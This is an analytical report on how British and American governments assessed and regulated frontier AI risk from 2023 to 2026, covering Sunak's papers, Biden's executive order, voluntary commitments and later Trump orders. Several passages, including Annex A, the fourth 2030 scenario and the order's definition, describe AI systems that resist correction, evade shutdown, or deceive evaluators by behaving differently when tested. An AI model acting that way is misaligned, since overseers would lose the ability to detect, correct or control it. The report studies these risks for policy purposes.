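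The white paper gave foundation models their own section and three consultation questions. Even so, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was among the groups that criticised it for lacking any significant mention of them, Tech Monitor reported. The critics were right that the paper placed no new duty on any developer.

The consultation was soon out of date. In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, welcomed the recognition that foundation models might need different rules from other AI. But it also observed that a lot had happened since March, including growing concern about risks to society as a whole.

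### The Downing Street meeting of 24 May 2023

Eight weeks after the white paper, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The statement was the first from No 10, the Prime Minister's office, to mention existential threats.

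The phrase committed Sunak to very little, because it shows only that the threat was discussed, not whether anyone in the room thought it was likely. The government also shared responsibility for the wording with the three companies. In the same statement Sunak stood by the white paper, describing its approach as deliberately "agile". This acknowledgement differed from earlier ones in the seniority of the person involved. The earlier ones were in the body of long policy documents, while this one was in a short news release about the Prime Minister.

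TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, based partly on information from two people with knowledge of the meeting. The visitors first discussed the economic opportunities with Sunak and his officials. Sunak then surprised them by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit in November, and each agreed to let the government examine new models before release.

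The Center for AI Safety did not publish that declaration until 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak might have seen it early, since organisers collect signatures before publication, or the sources might have merged two conversations. The joint statement also mentions neither the summit nor early access to models, and Sunak did not announce either until June. TIME's account is evidence that he raised the risks himself, which would count against the idea that the company heads pressed the subject on a reluctant Prime Minister, but it rests on anonymous recollections published 20 months later.

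Sunak's public language became stronger. About three weeks after the meeting, he told a London technology conference that AI's pioneers were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all".

During 2023, the government increasingly described its Foundation Model Taskforce in terms of safety. In March, ministers said the new taskforce would build British capability in foundation models and help the country benefit from them. The May statement kept that purpose but added that the taskforce would "advance approaches to AI safety". By October, Sunak was presenting its £100 million as more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided.

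### The three papers of October 2023

On 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit, the government released a discussion paper on frontier AI with two annexes. In the government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), technology secretary Michelle Donelan called the publication "a watershed moment" because no other country had formally summarised the risks.

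The press release also emphasised that the work drew on intelligence assessments, but this was true mainly of one paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. The paper covered generative AI (systems that create text, images or other content), looked only about 18 months ahead and excluded military uses. Officials expected such systems to amplify existing threats more than create new ones, and thought cyberattacks, fraud and impersonation were the most likely to cause harm. They also thought AI could help violent groups gather knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but that terrorists planning sophisticated physical attacks would almost certainly still struggle to obtain what they needed.

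Annex B does not mention loss of control or extinction. So when Sunak told the public that the intelligence agencies had contributed to a "stark warning", he was citing them on the risk of misuse, although his speech went on to discuss loss of control. The paper covered only the near term, so the omission does not show that the agencies dismissed the longer-term danger.

In the discussion paper itself, the science department described two ways people could lose control of AI, both of which Bengio and colleagues also set out that month. People might gradually hand decisions to AI, and the econommight come to depend on it so heavily that they could not easily stop even if they saw what was happening. Officials compared this with climate change.

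Alternatively, an AI system might work to reduce human control. It would need a disposition to do so, from its instructions or an unintended goal, and the ability to overcome countermeasures. Officials saw early signs of some relevant abilities, such as persuasion. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side, and many moved towards that side. But officials stated that no existing system could copy itself, adapt and survive on the internet without help.

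The paper shows more technical understanding than most members of Congress showed in the 2023 hearings. The department also had comments from eight outside reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how dangerous AI is. The paper therefore shows that parts of the civil service could put together a sound explanation, but it doesn't show that ministers could have given one.

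Officials presented even this warning as a way to protect the benefits of AI. In the introduction, the UK government said the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust in AI, which would permanently deny people its benefits. This is an odd emphasis for a paper that discusses permanent loss of control, but it matches the white paper, in which ministers had justified regulation largely as a way to build public trust and speed up adoption.

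### Why officials could not rule out an existential threat

The most careful official treatment of existential risk was the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, prepared it between April and September 2023 with help from more than 50 experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, Hassabis and Michael Wooldridge. The Lords committee had cited Wooldridge's evidence in 2018 on the lack of progress towards AGI. Seven of the 50 people the paper thanks by name worked at Google DeepMind.

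Officials found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned, misused or poorly controlled. They defined an existential threat as a risk of human extinction or the collapse of society. They added that many experts considered it highly unlikely, because AI systems would have to outpace safeguards, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off.

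They described three routes to catastrophe:

- **Misalignment:** A system that can improve itself and act in the physical world pursues its goals in ways that harm people, and resists correction.
- **Single point of failure:** One company gains such a lead that its model controls many essential systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- **Overreliance:** People give AI more and more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on technology they do not understand.

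The conditions that made the threat seem unlikely gave officials good reasons to doubt the misalignment route, but weaker reasons to doubt their other two. Under overreliance, the AI does not have to outwit anyone, because people hand over the critical systems themselves. It also does not have to resist being switched off if society can no longer function without it.

Officials also listed abilities that would make an existential threat more likely, including acting independently, evading shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems and self-improvement. Another was situational awareness, which might lead a model to behave differently in training and in use, so that its developers miss dangerous traits. Experts disagreed on whether developers would have to build these abilities deliberately or they might emerge by themselves. Officials pointed out that this matters for regulation, since a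 traditional ban works better against something people choose to build.

British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale, reproduced in the annex, on which "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20% and a "remote chance" means 5% or less. That 10 to 20% range is above the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey. The officials probably meant a much lower risk, because they were reporting experts' opinions rather than giving their own estimate, and elsewhere in the annex they wrote "very low likelihood". They gave no probability or date for an existential catastrophe.

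The annex's summary was more sceptical than researchers were overall. Many experts did think the risk very low, but the AI Impacts survey that same month found that nearly half of researchers were seriously concerned. Officials could not yet have seen those results, but they had the 2022 survey, which had the same median answers. They cited it on when AI might reach particular abilities and left out its estimates of extinction risk, though they cited an article questioning whether half of researchers really saw a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone.

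The discussion paper was more balanced on loss of control, reporting that many experts thought it very unlikely and many others thought it a real possibility. But it also claimed that many researchers, "if not most", neither expected human-level AI within 20 years nor agreed that it was a concern. The claim about timing was reasonable, but the claim about concern was doubtful, given how many researchers had expressed concern in the 2022 survey.

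Officials warned in the annex that many of those predicting AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that the need to attract investors was highly likely to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. The experts they consulted gave dates for AGI from 2025 to 2070, or said it would never arrive. Officials also warned that AI could be dangerous without being AGI, since a model might far exceed people at some tasks while remaining worse at others.

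### Five scenarios for 2030

The annex also set out five possible futures, which officials developed with more than 30 experts.

| Scenario | Leading AI systems in 2030 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source systems that plan and act with little oversight | Attacks on infrastructure; terrorists try to make bioweapons |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Capable but fairly narrow systems, run by large companies | Unemployment, poverty and a public backlash |
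| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems from many countries | Fraud, impersonation and espionage |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A system its developer calls AGI | Tests may miss deception or self-improvement |
| AI disappoints | Only modest advances on the models of 2023 | Disillusionment and weak productivity |

Officials intended these futures for testing policies and did not assign them probabilities. They left out new government intervention so that readers could consider what each policy would change. They also left out any mostly happy future, because most of the experts thought governments would have to act to deal with the risks fully.

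Only the fourth scenario raises existential risk, and it ends before any catastrophe. In it, evaluators cannot tell whether a system is safe or is hiding something because it recognises that it is being tested. This worry was mostly hypothetical in 2023, but by 2026 Bengio's group was reporting it as a practical problem.

### Whose assessment was it?

The UK government stated on the papers' web page that the papers did not represent government policy, and Annex A opens with a similar notice. Ministers nevertheless treated the papers as the government's own work. Sunak called them "our analysis", and Donelan later boasted that Britain had been the first government to publish "our assessment" of advanced AI.

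The disclaimer allowed officials to discuss extinction without requiring ministers to act on the findings. The annex listed possible safeguards, including compulsory reporting of large training runs and compulsory safety assessments. Because the paper was not policy, Sunak could publish it and reject new regulation on the same day.

### Sunak's speech

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered to the Royal Society that morning, Sunak (2023) began with weapons, terrorism and crime, then said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what people sometimes call superintelligence. He read out the one-sentence statement on extinction in full. He was now explaining an existential threat to the public, whereas five months earlier No 10 had mentioned only a discussion of such threats.

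He immediately tried to reassure his audience, saying this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". Some experts thought it would never happen, he said, but the consequences would be so serious that leaders had a duty to act. He summarised the dispute fairly, and his argument for precautions was sound.

Sunak also relied on the companies' warnings. He argued that leaders had to take the risks seriously when so many of the biggest developers were worried. In the annex, by contrast, officials advised caution about what those companies said. The two positions are compatible, since a company may exaggerate how soon it will build AGI and still be right that AGI would be dangerous. But Sunak did not suggest in the speech that the companies might benefit from sounding powerful.

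He announced what became the AI Safety Institute to build the government's own ability to test models, saying that companies should not be "marking their own homework". He did not propose new laws. He said that Britain had a presumption in favour of innovation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

Sunak's argument had the same weakness as the white paper's. Lawmakers do not need to understand a model fully to require its developer to share information about it. Without such a law, government testers depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. His case was stronger against detailed technical rules, which might have quickly become obsolete or required the wrong safeguards.

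The speech doesn't show how worried Sunak was in private. TIME's account suggests real concern, while his reassurance might have reflected honest doubt, a wish to avoid alarm, or both. His actions are clearer evidence. He devoted money and political attention to the danger but declined to impose legal duties on the companies.

### Critics on both sides

Several critics thought Sunak was too interested in distant dangers. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that experts still saw too much focus on speculative catastrophes and too little on harms AI was already causing. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), the engineer Lionel Tarassenko argued that extrapolation often does no better than chance and doubted the value of long-term speculation. The Government Office for Science had thanked him, among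 other experts, for help with Annex A.

Tarassenko's objection is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts. But if extrapolation is unreliable, so are confident predictions that AI will stay harmless, so the objection does not show that the danger is small. The scenarios were a sensible response because they let officials prepare for several outcomes without predicting which would occur.

Other critics accepted the concern about global risks but thought it too narrow. In *Government*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Gill and Shepley (2023) argued that ministers should also prepare Britain for AI's effects at home. Annex A partly agreed. It warned that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear, near-term ones would be inefficient, and said that measures against existing harms would probably help with some later ones.

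Parliament's committees were divided too. In August 2023 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a narrowly focused AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws. The committee feared that other countries' rules would become the standard if Britain waited. The speech in November contained no such bill. In February 2024 the Lords committee chaired by Baroness Stowell concluded that ministers had come to focus too narrowly on AI safety and needed to give more weight to opportunities and more immediate risks.

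The two committees' positions did not directly conflict. A short bill could have dealt with near-term harms, and Sunak's government worried a great deal about extinction without passing any AI law.

### February 2024: binding rules, eventually

Days after the Lords report, on 6 February, the UK government published its response to the white paper consultation. For the time being, ministers kept their plan to rely on existing regulators and voluntary commitments. Computer Weekly reported that they had "doubled down" on managing without specific AI legislation.

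Officials had changed their position on the longer term. They now wrote that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured", and made a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop highly capable general-purpose models. The March 2023 white paper had proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Officials now accepted that the most capable models posed a particular challenge to that approach, as the white paper had already suggested.

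Severe risks had also become more prominent. The 2023 white paper had described AGI and biosecurity in a text box as improbable dangers. The 2024 summary named biosecurity and alignment among "the most pressing risks of tomorrow", and Donelan's foreword listed "autonomy risks" alongside misuse and harms to society.

The summary gave no date for legislation. Ministers promised to act when they were "confident that it is the right thing to do", which let them support binding rules in principle while postponing them indefinitely. This wording could be a compromise between members of the government who disagreed on timing, but the published text does not show whether they did.

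### Labour's promise and what became of it

Sunak called an election for 4 July 2024 before introducing any such law. In its manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", essentially the companies that the Conservatives had singled out in February. The main parties now largely agreed on whom to regulate. The clearest difference was that Labour promised binding regulation, while the Conservatives had said only that it would be necessary one day.

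Labour's pledge did not mention extinction or loss of control. In the same sentence, Labour promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. A voter could have supported the pledge out of concern about present harms, and the text does not show how seriously Labour's leaders took the more extreme dangers.

After Labour won, its wording weakened. In the King's Speech of 17 July, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not include an AI bill among those planned for the session. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would follow in 2025.

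By June 2025, ministers had delayed Labour's AI bill by at least another year and were planning a broader one that would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work. TIME had pointed out in January 2025 that Labour had reason to avoid antagonising AI companies, which could expand in Britain or withdraw, because ministers hoped the industry would help a struggling economy. In July 2026, two years after the King's Speech, Britain still had no law of the kind Labour had promised.

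## What the US executive branch wrote and did, from the May 2023 White House meeting to the January 2025 repeal

President Joe Biden's administration said much less about how people might lose control of AI than Sunak's government, which explained the danger at length but placed no legal duties on companies. Biden's administration did more to make companies disclose what they were building, through an executive order, which is a president's written instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. A later president can cancel such an order with a signature, and Donald Trump cancelled this one on his first day back in office.

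### The meeting of 4 May 2023

Vice President Kamala Harris met four company heads at the White House that day: Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Nine senior officials joined her, including national security adviser Jake Sullivan, deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed and Arati Prabhakar, Biden's chief science adviser. The seniority of the group is good evidence that the White House was paying attention to AI five months after the release of ChatGPT.

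The May 2023 meeting is weaker evidence that officials had severe risks in mind. In its account of the meeting, the White House (2023) listed risks to "safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs, and democratic values". That list could cover almost any harm, but the account does not mention weapons, loss of control or extinction. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) named much the same harms and recalled her work protecting elderly people from online scams.

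Biden dropped in briefly and told the company heads that AI had "enormous potential and enormous danger". He said he hoped they could "educate us" about what society most needed for its protection, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. The remark may have been a courtesy, but Biden was also asking the companies which safeguards the public needed, which is what critics of industry capture worry about.

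No 10 did mention "existential threats" after Sunak's meeting, which took place twenty days after the White House one. Altman and Amodei attended both, so the difference in wording probably reflects what each government was willing to publish.

At the May 2023 White House meeting, officials and company heads discussed how open the companies should be with policymakers, how to evaluate AI systems, and how to protect them from attackers. The executive order's reporting requirement later covered all three subjects.

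### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 21 July the administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight commitments. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House text that sets them out, is far more specific than the account of the May meeting. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They would check whether a model made it easier to develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons or to find and exploit software flaws, and whether it could control physical equipment or copy itself.

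The check for self-copying matters most to this report because it concerns what a model might do without its operators' approval. Within eleven weeks, the administration went from listing "safety" in general to naming a specific warning sign for loss of control. It may have taken the idea from the companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already tested their models for self-copying.

Where the commitments concerned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 or any other model already released. When eight more companies signed in September, officials changed the rule, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. A company therefore had to test its next model even if rivals had long since released something better.

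The companies did not say what they would do if a test went badly. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, pointed out that the commitments do not require anyone to brief senior managers on the results before they decide whether to release a model.

The administration also did not arrange to check whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the 16 eventual signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained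 model, which a thief would need to copy to run it. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

Those scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of compliance, and a company has good reason to keep its security measures private. The study still supports a narrower conclusion about government capacity, which is that 17 months after the first announcement, an outsider could not tell whether many of the promises had changed anything.

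Officials called the commitments "only a first step" and wrote that managing the risks would take "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement".

### How Executive Order 14110 defined a dangerous model

Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) is 36 pages long, and most of it covers matters other than frontier models, such as visas, discrimination, consumer protection and workers' rights. Its opening paragraph lists fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security as risks, but does not list extinction.

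The severe risks appear in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a frontier model that could do serious harm. Such a model learns from broad data, mostly without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers), and works across many kinds of task. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of how it might do so:

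- **Weapons:** making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Cyberattack:** enabling powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target.
- **Evading control:** permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The last example is the closest the order comes to naming loss of control, but it is ambiguous. It could refer to a model deceiving its own developers or to a criminal using a model to hide from the authorities. The first reading is more natural because the phrase is "human control" and because the order's questions to companies also cover self-replication. Even so, an official could have approved the clause without ever considering that software might deceive its makers.

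The definition also covers models whose developers have added safeguards against dangerous use. Its drafters evidently knew that users can bypass or remove safeguards, so a model should be judged by its underlying abilities. Like the discussion paper in Britain, the definition is a sign that someone in the administration understood the technology.

### The reporting duty and its threshold

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. A company developing such a model, or showing that it intended to, had to report its training plans, who held the weights, how it protected them, and its red-teaming results to the government. Until officials wrote testing guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software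 flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

Companies only had to report. They did not have to run a particular test, reach a particular score or wait for permission, so the duty fell well short of the licensing that Altman had recommended to senators in May.

Nobody could apply the definition directly, because officials did not know whether a given model made bioweapons easier to build. The order therefore used a compute threshold until Commerce wrote a better test. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because a small specialised model might be dangerous in ways a small chatbot is not.

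GPT-4 shows how high the main threshold was. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from hardware and training time, puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Dividing by the threshold gives

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁶ = 0.21,

or about a fifth of the amount that triggered the duty. Epoch AI calls the estimate imprecise, but it would have to be almost five times too low for GPT-4 to have crossed the line. Later models came closer.

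| Model | Announced | Estimated operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460% |

Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. By these estimates, no model released in the nearly 15 months the order was in force was large enough to trigger the reporting duty. But the duty also covered planned and ongoing training, so the government could have learned about a model of Grok-3's size while xAI was still building it.

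Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a training run reaches 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so the rule covered sites that could train a reportable model in weeks.

Officials may have set the threshold this high because they shared the common expert view that the models of 2023 were not very dangerous but their successors might be. They may also have wanted a rule that the leading companies would accept easily, and this one cost those companies nothing at first. Clark (2024) estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $104 million, which very few companies had spent, and that a run at the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ cost about $10 million. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he was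 writing about rules for his own company, though that does not affect his arithmetic.

The rest of the order's safety provisions show which dangers officials found easiest to act on. The order directed the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, the Pentagon to commission a study of AI and biosecurity, and the Energy Department to build tests for nuclear, chemical and biological threats. It also began work on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which a would-be bioterrorist might need with or without AI. No provision directed an agency to study how developers might lose control of a model. Agencies already had experts on pathogens and nuclear material whom a president could assign to the work, but hardly anyone in government specialised in misaligned AI.

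### The Gladstone report

The State Department had commissioned a study that did cover loss of control. In the autumn of 2022, at about the time of ChatGPT's release, the department hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI, under a $250,000 contract. Its report, *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, came out in March 2024. The contract shows that somebody at the department thought the subject was worth paying to study before the public took an interest in it.

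Over more than a year, the Gladstone team spoke to more than 200 people, including officials, outside experts and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The team described two main dangers, weaponisation and loss of control, and warned that the worst case was an "extinction-level threat to the human species". Some laboratory employees told them in confidence that competition was leading managers to neglect safety. The team recommended that Congress create a new agency and make it illegal to train models with more than a set amount of compute without permission. They suggested that the limit might be just above the amount used to train the models of the day.

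Much of this evidence is hard to assess because readers cannot check anonymous interviews or know how the team chose whom to quote. The team also asked laboratory staff to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects during 2024. The estimates ranged from 4% to 20%, though the team warned that they were informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, which is a reason for caution about the higher figures but does not refute a forecast of 4%. Gladstone also sold advice on AI risk to governments, so it had a financial interest in the subject being seen as important.

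The Gladstone report carries a notice that it does not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government, and an official repeated this to CNN. No senior American official adopted its conclusions, whereas British ministers had quoted their own government's papers with approval even though those papers carried disclaimers. The report is therefore evidence of what the US government was told, but only weak evidence of what it believed.

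### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a better guide to the official view. Unlike Gladstone's report, it was binding on the agencies it addressed. The executive order had called for the memorandum, and Biden signed it on 24 October 2024. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as by far the fullest statement of its kind up to then.

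According to the document, the forces behind recent progress, including better algorithms, more efficient chips and growing investment, "show little sign of abating". It also described how AI could do harm without anyone intending it. By contrast, when Schmidt and Work introduced their commission's report in 2021, every threat they described had a human adversary behind it.

The memorandum told the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the Commerce Department, to test at least two frontier models before release. The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The last of these comes close to the scenario that most worries researchers such as Bengio, in which AI systems build more capable successors faster than people can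 check them.

The security agencies received narrower jobs. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, would run classified tests of how far AI could speed up cyberattacks "if misused". The Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks and work with others on chemical and biological ones. The civilian institute kept the testing for autonomy, which was unclassified. By late 2024 the White House treated loss of control as something to measure, but the agencies with the most money and secrecy were still working on misuse.

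The document's first objective was American leadership in AI, rather than caution, and its second was to use AI for national security. It warned that if the government moved too slowly, it would lose ground to "strategic competitors". Akash Wasil had described this response as usual in Washington.

The tests were voluntary and "subject to private sector cooperation". All the deadlines for the agencies' new testing work fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025. The shortest was 120 days, and the institute had 180 days, until 22 April, to test the first two models.

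### What officials later said had persuaded them

Several of the people involved have described how they came to take AI seriously. Their accounts need checking, because former officials seldom recall missing something, and interviewers seek out people who turned out to be right.

Prabhakar's account fits the record well. She told *Wired* in 2024 that she had taken a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 and shown Biden what ChatGPT could do. Two months later Biden asked company heads to "educate us", as someone might after seeing a striking demonstration and not yet knowing what to make of it.

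When Biden signed the order, Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that the president had been alarmed by faked images of himself and by software that cloned voices. Reed added that Biden had found more to worry about in the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI. The film cannot have started the policy, because it reached cinemas in July 2023, two months after the White House meeting and in the same month as the commitments. The alarm about fakes is easier to believe, since the order has a section on labelling and detecting them. If Reed is right, the president's own concern began with deception and impersonation, and his staff supplied the clauses on weapons and control.

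Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, gave the account that describes the most foresight. In March 2025 he told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that he expected something close to AGI within about four years, based mostly on visible trends rather than secret intelligence. The documents partly support his account. The administration would not have set a threshold five times above GPT-4 if it had expected no further progress, and the memorandum's passage on the forces behind AI makes the same case from trends. But the memorandum gives no date for AGI and says that nobody could predict technological change with certainty. Buchanan may have held the stronger view all along and failed to get it into a text that many agencies had to approve, or he may have become more certain afterwards.

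In his last days in office, Sullivan told Axios that AI could lead to catastrophe and that it differed from nuclear weapons and space technology because private companies were developing it outside the government's control. The same observation about private companies had appeared in the memorandum three months earlier. These accounts all come from the White House and don't show how many people in the departments shared these views.

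### The repeal and American policy since then

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through another order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Within days he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it and to write a new plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025). Wang and colleagues point out that the companies' voluntary commitments remained in place because nobody had undone them.

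Biden's advisers left, and some knowledge must have gone with them. But the new administration kept naming many of the same dangers. Its July 2025 plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, called for government tests of national security risks in frontier models, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and research on how to understand and control AI systems, though its list of ways to build AI faster and remove rules was much longer. Biden's security memorandum also stayed formally in force for more than 16 months after the repeal of the executive order. This looks more like a change of priorities than a loss of knowledge. The repeal did end the duty to report, just as companies began to train models large enough for it to apply.

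In 2026 the administration returned to the subject because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic gave the model to about 20 trusted organisations at first and later to 150, so that they could repair their systems, and worked with the federal government because of the danger to American infrastructure. On 2 June Trump signed an order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", directing agencies to strengthen their cyber defences, Lawfare reported. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called it a notable departure for an administration that had put innovation first.

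The new order asks companies to let the government see powerful models before release. Officials decide which models count with a classified test of what they can do in cyberattacks, as described in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. This improves on Biden's order in one respect, because it measures a model's abilities instead of the compute used to train it. It is also narrower, since a model that could help make a pathogen or deceive its developers would not count on those grounds. Participation is voluntary, and the text rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory licence.

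Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also requires the systems they use to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it, a definition an alignment researcher would recognise. Much of the text, however, is about control over suppliers. The threat it describes most concretely is a company switching off or altering an AI system that soldiers depend on without the government's approval, and agencies must make sure that no company can do this.

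Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a more cautious stance in both the order of 2 June and the memorandum, while Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) read the memorandum as putting speed of adoption first. Klare's reading fits the order, which set up a regular process for early access to new models. Google, Microsoft and other companies had already agreed the month before to give the government access for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner. The memorandum fits the Small Wars Journal reading better. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justified dropping Biden's version by saying it had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". That objection concerns the safeguards' effect on adoption and leaves open whether the dangers were real.

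Officials finished the framework for testing new models in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). They had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen the June order, arguing that people should not have to accept AI's most consequential results simply because they trust institutions.

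## Joint declarations and the positions of the EU, China and the UN

Biden's executive order and Britain's policy papers each needed agreement within only one government. A joint declaration needs agreement among many governments, any of which can object to a sentence. Some governments that sign will therefore believe more than the text contains, while others sign because it requires nothing of them. Leaked drafts, missing signatures and what governments did afterwards can help tell these cases apart.

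### The guest list at Bletchley Park

The British organisers limited the summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 to about 100 people. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, says they wanted a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil society groups that had already thought about the subject. Discussion would focus on misuse and loss of control.

Nine of the countries at the UK AI summit belonged to none of the main groups already discussing AI policy (the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI), according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. They were China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

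China's invitation caused a row in Sunak's own party. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) reports that his predecessor, Liz Truss, urged him to withdraw it and work with allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance on China "smells of appeasement", according to The Independent. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had argued in September that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding a leading AI nation (HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*). Sunak made the same case in his October speech.

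One side in the dispute over inviting China worried about what the Chinese state might do with AI, a danger that a seat at a summit does little to reduce. The other side worried about a system that nobody controls, or a pathogen made by terrorists, and for those dangers an accident in China matters as much as one in Britain. Sunak invited China despite the political damage, which is some evidence that he took the other side's worries seriously. He also had a simpler motive, since a text backed by both Washington and Beijing would make his summit look like a success.

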